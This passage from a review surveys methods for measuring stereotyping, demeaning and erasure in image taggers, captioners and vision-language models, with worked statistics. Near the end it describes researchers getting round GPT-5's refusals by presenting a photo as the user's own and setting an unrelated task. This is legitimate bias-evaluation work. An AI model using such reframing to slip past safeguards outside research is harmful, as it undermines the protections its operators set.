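Sometimes people disagree about the construct itself. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. An investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a dispute about values that the two sides argued in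 mathematical terms, which made it harder for the people affected to take part. They think researchers can still measure contested ideas, provided they state which understanding they are using.

Validity is also a practical concern for people who test commercial systems. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. All 12 had rejected public tests that they considered invalid or too remote from their own product. One found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained gendered words. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such problems are, but Jacobs and Wallach's questions would lead us to expect them.

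### Testing the taxonomy on image captions

Wang, Barocas and two colleagues, who had all worked on the taxonomy, tried to apply it in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022). They studied VinVL, then a leading system for describing a picture in one sentence, on 17,360 pictures from COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs with captions by paid workers, and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, whose pictures and captions come from the web. They used several techniques for each harm because they expected each technique to capture only part of it.

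One way to measure stereotyping was to look for words that should not have been in a caption. Such a word might name something absent from the picture, be more specific than the picture justified, or describe something a picture cannot show, such as a person's occupation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the system might be using stereotypes to supply such words. The technique flagged 65% of the COCO captions and 79% of the others.

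These figures are nowhere near the true rate of stereotyping, and Wang and colleagues present them as an over-inclusive upper bound. The dictionary they used classes a street as a type of road, for instance, so a caption could count as too specific for saying "street" where an annotator had written "road". To find the more suspicious cases, they calculated how strongly each word $w$ was associated with any social group $g$:

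$$\max_g \left[P(g,w) - P(g)\,P(w)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is zero when the word and the group occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. The researchers kept words that scored above 0.005 and ranked them by how often the system used them wrongly. This puts wrong uses of "baby" ahead of wrong uses of "apple", but a person still has to decide whether a stereotype explains the error.

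Another technique measures which objects captions mention. A caption includes only a few of the things in a picture, so the choice can stereotype even when every word is correct. For COCO, Wang and colleagues tested whether the chance of mentioning an object depended on the perceived gender of the largest person in the picture, after controlling for the sizes and positions of common objects. They found a difference for 23 types of object. For example, captions left out ties more often when the person was a woman and dresses more often when the person was a man.

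The example pictures suggest different explanations for the two results, despite their apparent symmetry. The unmentioned ties were on women in the foreground, while the unmentioned dresses were on people in the background behind a man, where leaving them out is reasonable. The number of object types that showed a difference is also weak evidence, because the analysis started from 500 types and that many tests could produce up to about 25 differences by chance.

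The counts of demeaning words depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues treated words with several meanings. Their best estimate for the system's COCO captions was zero, but the count rose to 977 if they included every word with any demeaning sense. For Conceptual Captions, the best estimate was 28, within a range from 7 to 613. By the same best-estimate method, 58 of the human captions for COCO contained a demeaning word, so the system did better than the people whose captions it had learned from. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the system's blander, less varied vocabulary.

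Wang and colleagues also tested whether captions more often failed to mention people with darker skin. The difference was 1.1 percentage points in the system's captions, with a margin of error of 1.6, and close to zero in the human captions. They suggest that the system may be amplifying the harm, but the margin of error is too wide to support that conclusion, since the system's difference could easily be zero too.

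Using several techniques made it easier to see where each one failed, and the tie and dress examples show why someone has to look at the pictures. But combining techniques doesn't guarantee a valid result. The tests of ties, dresses and missing people all relied on the same annotators' judgements of gender or skin tone, so any mistakes in those labels would affect every test. Jacobs and Wallach warn more generally that agreement between measures that share a flaw can create false confidence.

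### What a system does and what happens to people

Wang and colleagues counted words but did not measure whether readers of the captions came to think less of women or Black people. Such measurements are rare. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems, drawn from 257 papers. None of the 104 measures of representational harm examined how users interacted with a system's output. Across the whole collection, the review found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. The search ended in early 2024, so it may have missed more recent work.

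Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that definitions of representational harm should cover effects on people's thoughts and emotions. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, include both behaviour and effects but separate them, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what someone does in saying something and what happens as a result. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one possible result is that somebody passes the salt. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does with words, and representational harm as the result when those words entrench a harmful social hierarchy.

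Corvi and colleagues also use narrower definitions. A stereotyping statement presents members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of a genuine member. A demeaning statement disempowers a group by setting it apart, but doesn't involve the idea of a genuine member. An erasing statement makes the social hierarchy look simpler than it is, for example by denying that a group exists. They therefore remove reifying from Katzman's list of harms and reclassify it, along with the denial of self-identification, as a consequence of the statements a system produces.

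This helps an auditor avoid confusing causes with effects, but it fits image tags less well than sentences. Corvi and colleagues treat tags as generated language, though the tag "nurse" on one woman's photograph isn't a claim about women. The stereotype may appear only across thousands of pictures, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need to be adapted for measures based on distributions or performance.

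### When one remedy causes another harm

Removing tags for social groups makes a system less likely to reify those groups, and may protect people for whom being identifiable is dangerous. But it can also erase the groups, so that someone searching an archive for women's marches would find only the tags "people" and "street". Katzman and colleagues point out that naming a group can bring recognition of injustices it has suffered, and that naming a privileged group, such as men, can draw attention to its privilege.

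The same problem arises with objects. If a developer drops the tag "menorah" because the system sometimes misapplies it, the tag can no longer offend anyone, but the system also can't recognise real menorahs. Filters can also erase people, as when the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, some of it demeaning to women, and took down posts from queer communities as well.

Developers can reduce stereotyping by making the distribution of tags more equal, but this can hide real differences between groups that matter. In the hospital example, 60% of the men and 40% of the women are doctors. To label half of each group "doctor", an otherwise perfect classifier would have to call 20 male doctors nurses and 20 female nurses doctors, which would conceal that fewer of the women had become doctors. Katzman and colleagues consider this a form of erasure because it denies that belonging to a group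 affects people's lives.

The best compromise depends on who will use the tags. A social media company might drop a tag that often stereotypes people, since most users can see the picture. A developer who makes image descriptions for blind users might keep the tag and accept some errors, because leaving out who is in the picture could be worse.

### Accuracy or equal standing

These conflicts raise the question of what a tagger should aim for. Engelmann and Susser discuss image searches that Safiya Noble analysed in 2013, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, so they would meet a standard of accuracy. Engelmann and Susser think the results arguably still reinforced associations that keep women in lower-status positions.

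They would judge a depiction by whether it supports or undermines equal social standing. This standard comes from the political theorist Nancy Fraser's idea of "parity of participation", which holds that a just society lets its adult members deal with one another as peers. That requires both enough material resources and cultural norms that don't devalue some kinds of people. On this view, a depiction can be unjust even if it is accurate, because what matters is whether it contributes to somebody's lower status. Inaccuracy alone doesn't make it unjust. White supremacists may say that equality injures their self-esteem, but the standard rules out that complaint because satisfying it would subordinate other people.

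Engelmann and Susser have two further objections to accuracy. The company that builds the system usually keeps the power to decide what counts as an accurate picture of a group, even when it consults the people concerned. Members of a group also disagree about what defines it, and their views change, so a dataset that averages their answers can give the group an official description that its members still dispute.

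The strongest reply is that equal standing is too hard to measure or agree on. An auditor can count wrong labels before a product launches but has no similar way to measure parity of participation. A company could claim to meet the standard and its critics could deny it, with no test to settle the dispute. Engelmann and Susser concede much of this. They say that no objective marker shows when a society has achieved parity, and they quote Fraser's view that no algorithmic metric can calculate it. They want people to settle such questions through public debate. They also accept that reasonable arguments exist against making search results more diverse than reality, and that doing so might make a system less reliable and less trusted.

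Accuracy is easy to count, which is a good reason to keep accuracy metrics, but that doesn't make accuracy the right goal. Choosing it as the goal is also a value judgement. Following Jacobs and Wallach's advice, researchers can specify one part of equal standing and measure that, for example by testing whether people who see a set of tags rate women as less competent.

The two standards conflict less often for image taggers than for image search. Calling a female doctor a nurse violates both. They differ mainly on which of several true tags to show, and even then a developer can often satisfy both. For example, a tagger can show "doctor" as readily for female doctors as for male doctors without misdescribing anyone.

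## Stereotyping that an accuracy gap does not show

A tagger can recognise female and male doctors equally often and still call every woman it gets wrong a nurse. An auditor who compared its accuracy on the two groups would find no problem. The argument behind this example has four premises:

1. Whether a tag stereotypes someone depends on what the tag is and which group the person belongs to. "Nurse" on a female doctor fits an old belief about women. "Surgeon" may be just as wrong, but it fits no such belief.
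2. Accuracy depends only on whether a tag matches the correct answer, so all wrong tags count the same.
3. Correct tags can stereotype too, if a tagger mentions different true things about different groups. They all count as successes.
4. Accuracy can differ between groups for reasons that have nothing to do with stereotypes, such as poor lighting.

The size of an accuracy gap, even a gap of zero, therefore does not establish whether a classifier stereotypes. The choice of wrong tag also matters. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in surveys that errors differ in whether they reflect stereotypes and in how harmful people consider them.

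### Three models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical test set contains 100 female and 100 male doctors, none of them surgeons. Three models each tag 80 of the women and 80 of the men correctly but make different mistakes.

| Model | Women tagged "doctor" | Women tagged "nurse" | Women tagged "surgeon" | Men tagged "doctor" | Men tagged "nurse" | Men tagged "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
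| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

All three models have an accuracy gap of zero and a worst-group accuracy of 80%, but all of model B's errors fit the stereotype, and all of model C's go against it.

Cramér's V separates model A from the other two. Both groups get the same mix of tags from model A, so its V is 0. If model B's tags did not depend on gender, each group would have 10 "nurse" tags and 10 "surgeon" tags. Four cells of the table are each off by 10, which gives

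$$\chi^2 = 4 \times \frac{10^2}{10} = 40, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{40}{200}} \approx 0.45.$$

Swapping two labels leaves V unchanged, so model C also scores 0.45. A model that labeled the 20 women "dentist" and the 20 men "pharmacist" would get the same score, though that difference probably means little to anyone.

The calculation covers only doctors, so differences in the jobs that women and men hold cannot raise V as they did in the hospital example. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) also calculates V separately for each true profession, so a model that makes no errors always scores zero.

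Real models are unlikely to balance their errors this neatly. One that mistakes female doctors for nurses will often recognise a smaller share of them than of male doctors, and the accuracy gap is then a useful warning. But even a large gap does not show the direction of the errors. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example in which 30 of the 40 women pictured are painting and the classifier is always right about men. If it labels all 40 women as painting, it exaggerates the link between women and painting, but if it recognises only 20 of the 30 painters, it weakens the link. In both cases it makes 10 errors on the 40 women, so the accuracy gap is 25 points.

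### One demeaning tag in 100,000

An accuracy gap is even less likely to show stereotyping when the demeaning tag is rare. Suppose a tagger puts such a tag on one in 100,000 photographs of one group and never on the other, and is otherwise equally accurate on both. The accuracy gap is then 0.001 percentage points. In a test with 100,000 photographs per group and accuracy around 90%, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 0.13 points, more than 100 times as much.

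Dividing one group's error rate by the other's makes small differences easier to see, but if one group always has twice the error rate of the other, the ratio stays at 2 even as both rates fall towards zero. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) argues that researchers have largely overlooked how metrics behave when errors are rare. It proposes a metric based on sample size analysis, which calculates how many observations a statistical test needs. With conventional settings (80% power and 95% confidence), distinguishing an error rate of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million photographs per group.

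For a tag this rare, an auditor would do better to search the model's output for the tag and look at every picture that received it. The auditor then doesn't need correct labels for the millions of other pictures.

### Error rates for each tag

In the three-model example, auditors can go beyond accuracy and compare how often female and male doctors receive the tag "nurse". The rates are 20% and 0% for model B, and 0% and 20% for model C, so the comparison shows both the size and the direction of the difference. Auditors can therefore detect model B's stereotyping from its output, without looking inside the model.

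A tagger may have 1,000 possible tags, and it is hard to know which ones to compare. Statistical corrections can reduce the false alarms that so many comparisons produce, but they cannot identify which of the remaining differences are stereotypes. For example, if only the men in a test set wear neckties, an accurate tagger will apply "necktie" more often to men.

An auditor who searched only for offensive tags would miss the harm that harmless-looking tags can do. Katzman and colleagues give the example of "beautiful", which insults nobody in any single photograph but demeans a group if its members get the tag less often than other people.

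### Stereotyping as a distortion

A formal definition of stereotyping might reduce the need for a list. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, define it as a distortion in the way data represent people, which can happen before a model assigns any label. They treat each person as a point $p$ whose coordinates are the person's features. One member of the group, $c$, serves as the stereotypical example, and every other member moves towards it:

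$$p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha c.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ everyone in the group looks identical to the example. The features of people outside the group do not change. In a variant, only some features of people in the group change, because someone who believes that all Asians are good at maths may have no particular belief about their sporting ability.

Abbasi and colleagues also use a probabilistic version, which they take from work by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. Here stereotyping exaggerates whatever distinguishes a group $G$ from everyone else, $\bar{G}$. The perceived share of the group with trait $t$ is

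$$P_{\text{st}}(t \mid G) = \frac{P(t \mid G)\,R(t)^{\rho}}{\sum_s P(s \mid G)\,R(s)^{\rho}}, \qquad R(t) = \frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid \bar{G})},$$

where a larger $\rho$ means stronger stereotyping. Suppose 30% of the women in a hospital are nurses, compared with 10% of the men. With $\rho = 1$, the perceived share of nurses among the women rises to 62%. The belief starts from a real difference and roughly doubles the number.

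Under the geometric definition, a model can stereotype without making any errors. If its representations of female doctors move halfway towards the boundary between "doctor" and "nurse" but none crosses it, the tags and the accuracy gap stay the same. However, a small change to a picture may now be enough to make the model tag a female doctor as a nurse.

Measuring $\alpha$ or $\rho$ requires knowing how the data would have looked without stereotyping, which nobody can observe. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the two groups would have looked much the same, and use the majority group to estimate the undistorted version of the other. That assumption fails whenever the groups really differ. They also tested their methods only on artificial data that they had distorted themselves. In one test, they exaggerated the link between being Asian and being good at maths, and a simple classifier then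 selected more Asian candidates for interview. Their correction removed much of the effect. They acknowledge that nobody had checked the geometric version against how people actually stereotype.

A more recent geometric definition uses quantities that anyone with access to the model can calculate. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, require the vector for an image or text in a CLIP-type model to be equally similar to the vectors for each group, such as those for "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor". But neutrality in this sense differs from the absence of stereotypes. A photograph of a woman could fail the test just because its vector reflects that she looks like a woman.

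### Bias amplification

The training data offer a more practical point of comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, asked whether models link activities and objects with gender more strongly than their training pictures do. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, they calculate

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')},$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of pictures that show the activity with a person of that gender. They calculate this share for the training pictures and again for the model's predictions on new pictures. Bias amplification is the average increase in the share of whichever gender each activity favoured in training.

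The pictures in imSitu, one of their datasets, are labeled with an activity and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but only 16% in the model's predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Average amplification was 5 percentage points across 212 activities in imSitu and 3.6 points across 66 object types in COCO.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep the gender ratio for each activity or object close to its ratio in training. On the test pictures, amplification fell by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, while the standard performance scores barely changed, from 24.14% to 24.01% for imSitu and from 45.40% to 45.38% for COCO. These scores were therefore almost useless for detecting a large change in how the models assigned gender. The experiment did not compare performance on women and men, so it is less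 direct evidence about the accuracy gap.

Wang and Russakovsky found serious faults in this measure. In COCO, men appear in about 71% of the pictures of men or women but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens are linked with women. The measure treats ovens as linked with men because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. The model exaggerated the link with women, lowering men's share of oven pictures by 10 points in its predictions, and the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

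The measure also mixes two kinds of error, because the model predicts both the object and the person's gender. The men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The increase came from the model's guesses about gender, since it labelled 78% of the people pictured with keyboards as men when the true figure was 70%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, so retraining the keyboard detector would not have fixed the cause of the increase.

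Much of the amplification measured on COCO came from the model predicting "man" too often, for 75.6% of pictures when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the decision threshold to remove this excess, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The model may still have been biased, because the measure's faults could let opposite errors cancel out.

Their replacement, directional bias amplification, separates errors about the object from errors about gender. For the influence of a person's group $a$ on a tag $t$, it is

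$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\left[P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)\right],$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{T}|$ are the numbers of groups and tags, $\hat{T}_t=1$ means that the model applied the tag, and $T_t=1$ means that the tag is correct. The sign $s_{at}$ is $+1$ if the group and the tag occur together more often than expected by chance in the data, and $-1$ otherwise.

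This measure can distinguish all three models in the doctor example. If the training pictures link "nurse" with women, the scores for that tag are 0 for model A, $+0.10$ for model B and $-0.10$ for model C. The sign of the score shows the direction, which V does not.

But the data do not always show which links are harmful. Google's training pictures presumably never paired Black people with the label "gorilla". The sign for that pair would then be $-1$, and the measure would count the gorilla tags as a small reduction in bias.

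A model that is always right also gets a score of zero, however skewed the data are. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their measure detects only the bias a model adds to what is already in the data, and they advise against relying on it where a model should not reproduce the data's patterns. They found that scores could vary considerably between training runs of the same kind of model, even when accuracy hardly changed. A single score without error bars is therefore weak evidence, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed had none.

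*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the directional approach to image captions. It notes that an earlier extension, designed for several attributes at once, could not distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease, the same weakness V has. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts the directional measure to software that scores English learners' work.

### Correct tags about congresswomen's hair

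Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, studied image tags that can be accurate and still stereotype people. They ran the official portraits of US Congress members through Google Cloud Vision, a commercial tagging service. The portraits suit the study because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera.

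After adjusting for race, age and party, Schwemmer and colleagues estimated that a woman's portrait received 5.3 tags about her body or physical traits, compared with 1.8 for a man's. Men received more tags about occupation, 4.7 compared with 3. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google's service gave to women more often than to men. The service tagged more than half of the women "hairstyle" but hardly any of the men, although by the researchers' count women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair.

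Most of these tags were defensible individually. In a separate check on 9,250 pictures that the politicians had tweeted, paid workers generally agreed with the service's tags, with exceptions such as "girl" for adult women. Amazon's service also used "teen" and "kid" for women, though nobody in the portraits was under 34, and Microsoft's used "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits that contained neither. But correcting such mistakes would not change the emphasis on women's hair.

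Schwemmer and colleagues define this kind of bias using conditional demographic parity, which requires that when something is in the picture, the tagger tags it equally often for each group. For a single tag, this is the same as equal opportunity. An ordinary comparison of error rates could therefore catch the skew if the ground truth listed everything worth mentioning in each picture and counted a missing tag for visible hair as an error. Such complete lists hardly exist, because a picture has so many true descriptions. Auditors more often check whether the tags a service produced are right, which cannot reveal the tags it left out.

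The same service also had a conventional performance gap. It detected a woman in 75.5% of the women's portraits and a man in 85.8% of the men's. In the tweeted pictures, it detected 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men that human coders saw. A standard audit would have flagged this gap. But if a developer had closed it by improving the detection of women, the service would still have described them by their looks.

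The skew can also mislead people who use the tags as data. Google's service tagged about 5% of the pictures tweeted by congresswomen with "girl", compared with 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. A political scientist might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children, but some of the "girls" could have been the congresswomen themselves.

These results describe the services as they were several years ago, and Google has since removed gender labels from its public service. Many newer vision-language models refuse to answer questions about a pictured person's job or character, which makes older tests hard to repeat. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of sampled prompts from four such tests.

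Hirota and colleagues avoided the refusals by presenting the photograph as a picture of the user and giving the model a task unrelated to the photograph. In one task, the model wrote a story about an imaginary person, and in another it answered multiple-choice exam questions. They then measured how unequal the results were for different groups of users, on a scale from 0 to 100.

All 20 models tested changed their stories with the user's apparent gender. Characters were more often mechanics when the user looked like a man and more often nurses when the user looked like a woman. The open model InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.03 for gender differences in its characters but only 1.36 for gender differences in exam accuracy. GPT-5 scored 14.53 and 0.50 on the same measures.

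The two scores are not strictly comparable. Stories can feature dozens of jobs, so the characters will differ somewhat between groups by chance, and part of GPT-5's 14.53 may be noise. Chance much less plausibly explains a score of 48. Writing stories is also a different task from tagging. Still, an auditor who compared only exam accuracy would have found almost no difference between women and men.

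### Gaps caused by lighting or hidden bodies

An accuracy gap can also appear where there is no stereotype. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied face-matching software, which scores how similar two photographs are. For pairs of police mugshots showing the same woman, scores tended to be lower for white women than for Black women. Many of the white women's photographs were overexposed, which wiped out facial detail.

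Pangelinan and colleagues selected pairs from each group so that the two photographs in a pair differed in brightness by the same small amount. In the 1,000 best-matched pairs per group, the distance between the groups' score distributions was 46.8% smaller than in the full set. Selecting pairs by the pattern of light and dark across the face reduced it by 57.6%. The selected women may have differed in other ways too, and a substantial part of the gap remained. Even so, the results suggest that much of the difference comes from exposure, which is not a form of stereotyping.

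*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment that degraded synthetic faces. As the images got worse, differences between race and gender groups shrank for false matches and grew for missed matches. An auditor could therefore find that poor image quality narrows or widens the gap, depending on which error they count.

Innocent explanations for an accuracy gap need testing too. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that pedestrian detection models did better on people with lighter skin, by 4 to 10 points on standard precision scores. Differences in how often lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians appeared at night or behind other objects did not explain the gap. The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, which is another possible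 cause.

Ruling out darkness and occlusion as causes does not make the gap evidence of stereotyping, because failing to detect a pedestrian does not involve applying a belief about a group to that person. Missed detections are a safety problem, and the accuracy gap is a sensible way to look for it. But the evidence for this gap was limited. Wilson and colleagues had skin-tone labels for only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians in their validation set, and estimated that they would need about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively, to confirm a 5-point difference.

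## Exclusion when a group or a label is missing from the test

The pedestrian study could compare two groups because the data recorded skin tone and both groups appeared in the pictures. Erasure, the failure to recognise a group or things tied to its identity, often happens where one of these conditions fails or where the model lacks the right label. If the model lacks a label, an accuracy gap shows the problem only when the auditor tests for that label anyway. If a group has very few test images, the measured gap is mostly due to chance. If the data don't record the group, the auditor cannot calculate a gap for it.

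### Labels that do not exist

Katzman and colleagues give the example of a tagger with a tag for "Bible" but none for "Quran" or "Torah". Suppose an auditor tests it on 100 photographs of each book. The tagger could score 100% on all three if "book" counts as a correct answer, but it scores 0% on Qurans and Torahs if only the specific name counts. An auditor who took the test labels from the tagger's own list would leave out those two books and find no gap.

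A tagger can also erase things even when every tag is correct. In another of Katzman's examples, it gives dishes from the Global North their specific names but tags dishes from the Global South only as "food". Counting how often each cuisine's dishes get specific names would reveal this.

An auditor can find missing labels by reading a dataset's label list, without testing any images, but has to know what ought to be there. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this for household objects. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes around the world, with each household's income. They took the 100 objects that appeared least often in it, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and searched for them in the label lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's usual list of 1,000 categories had 8 of them. Open Images had 61, but it has almost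 20,000 labels. GeoDE, which was designed to be geographically diverse, had none of them among its 40 labels.

Thirty-four of the objects were not listed in any dataset. The matching was automatic, so a few may appear under other names, and rare objects are the most likely to be missing from any list. Still, a classifier limited to ImageNet's 1,000 labels cannot name 92 of the objects, however accurate it is on the rest.

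One reason labels are missing is that dataset builders usually start from English words. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that some clothing styles, cultural events and household items have no English name. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, but someone still has to think of the label.

### ImageNet's person categories

Adding labels does not always help. The full version of ImageNet has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, which come from WordNet, a database of English words. Of these, 2,832 describe people, and some of those were slurs. Katzman and colleagues cite *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, as one of the works that uncovered lewd tags and images in widely used datasets.

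Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all of ImageNet's person categories. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 labels as unsafe because they were offensive in themselves or could offend when misapplied, as labels for religion and sexual orientation can. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 labels brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 158 scored 4 or more. Yang and colleagues planned to delete the unsafe categories and advised against training models on the 1,081 that scored below 4.

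High accuracy on a category does not show that the category is sound. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on the others. But it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts.

The pictures came from search engines, which favour distinctive results. A search for Bahamians, for example, will find people in traditional costume. A classifier could learn that Bahamians are people in costume and score well on test pictures from the same search, yet fail to recognise most Bahamians.

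Deleting sensitive labels such as "Zen Buddhist" can also exclude groups, because a model without that label cannot help a user find pictures of Buddhists. Still, omitting that label is easier to defend than listing "Bible" while leaving out "Quran", because a photograph can show a Quran but not a person's beliefs.

### Groups with too few images

Yasser and colleagues tested CLIP on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from the FACET dataset. Only 55 showed people whom the dataset records as non-binary. The researchers required at least 20 photographs of a group in an occupation before running a statistical test. No occupation had more than 10 photographs of non-binary people, the number for singers, so the tests compared only women and men.

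Suppose a model labels 7 of those 10 singers correctly. Its measured accuracy is 70%, but luck has a large effect on a sample this small. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true accuracy $p$ that is reasonably compatible with the result:

$$|0.7-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10}}.$$

The square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 10, and the factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

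$$1.384p^2 - 1.784p + 0.49 \le 0,$$

which holds for values of $p$ from about 0.40 to 0.89. If the model's accuracy on male singers were exactly 80%, it could be 40 points worse on non-binary singers or 9 points better.

Combining occupations still leaves a wide interval. If the model were right about 39 of all 55 people, the interval would run from about 58% to 81%, and the result would mix easy occupations with hard ones. Measuring an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 people. An auditor would need roughly 148,000 photographs to find that many at FACET's rate of one non-binary image in 462.

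Yasser and colleagues had good statistical reasons to leave the group out, but a reader who sees only the resulting "gender" score could assume that it covers everyone. Overall accuracy would barely reflect errors on this group, because getting all 55 images wrong would lower it by at most 0.22 points. An auditor in this position could publish the count and the interval, and look at each of the 55 images. Looking at them cannot establish an error rate, but it might reveal a demeaning label.

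### Groups the data do not record

If a classifier can output only "male" or "female", its accuracy on non-binary people is 0%, and training it on more pictures will not help. This failure does not show up in a test set with the same two categories.

Transgender women and men do fit those two categories, but an audit can still hide errors about them. For example, a test set might have 1,000 women, of whom 20 are transgender. A classifier might correctly label 960 of the other 980 women, but only 10 of the 20 transgender women. Its accuracy on women would then be 97%. If it is 98% accurate on men, the gap between men and women is one point, although accuracy on transgender women is 48 points lower than on other women.

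Now suppose that annotators guessed everyone's gender from the photographs and made the same 10 mistakes about transgender women that the classifier made. The test set lists those women as men, so the classifier's errors count as correct answers. Accuracy on the 990 people still labeled as women rises to 98%, and the gap disappears.

Labelling test images with self-reported gender would let the test count the errors it now misses, and recording who is transgender would show whether those errors affect transgender people more often. Neither change would address the objection that gender cannot be determined from appearance, for which Katzman and colleagues cite Os Keyes (2018) and Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019).

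Many other groups are missing from the data for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues considered annotating ImageNet's pictures with the characteristics that American anti-discrimination law protects, but judged that only colour, gender and age were visible enough, which left out religion and disability, among others. For gender, they used "Male", "Female" and "Unsure". "Unsure" included both unclear pictures and people of diverse gender expression, so low accuracy on it could mean either that the pictures were unclear or that the model performs poorly on those people.

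Sometimes an auditor can test for exclusion without group labels. Katzman and colleagues suggest editing an assistive device, such as a wheelchair, into a picture of a person and checking whether the tag "person" disappears. Clumsy editing could also make the tag disappear, so adding an unrelated object would be a useful comparison.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Accuracy gaps have worked well for comparing how models classify household objects from different parts of the world. DeVries and colleagues tested six image-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on 117 types of object from Dollar Street. The photographs came from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted a photograph as correctly recognized if any of a system's top five answers matched the label.

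The six systems were about 10% less accurate on pictures from homes with a monthly income below $50 than on those from homes with more than $3,500. Their accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on pictures from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on those from the United States. All six labelled a picture of soap from a Nepalese home as food.

Those systems date from February 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) compares a newer image model with two earlier ones by household income and region:

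| Model | Low-income homes | High-income homes | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

Both gaps shrank because scores rose more for poorer homes and for Africa, not because they fell for the groups that were ahead. But if the scores are read as percentages correct, SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many errors on low-income homes as on high-income ones, and DINOv3 made 3.3 times as many. The ratio rose because errors fell by a larger proportion for richer homes, even though poorer homes gained more points.

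*SigLIP 2* (2025) presents a family of CLIP-type models whose accuracy on Dollar Street differs by 28 to 33 points between income levels. In eight comparisons with earlier models of the same size and image resolution, the income gap fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The developers had also adjusted the training data to reduce gender bias, but this did little to narrow the income gap. In one of the eight comparisons, a measure of how strongly the model linked random objects with one gender fell from 35.5% to 7.3%, while the income gap fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points.

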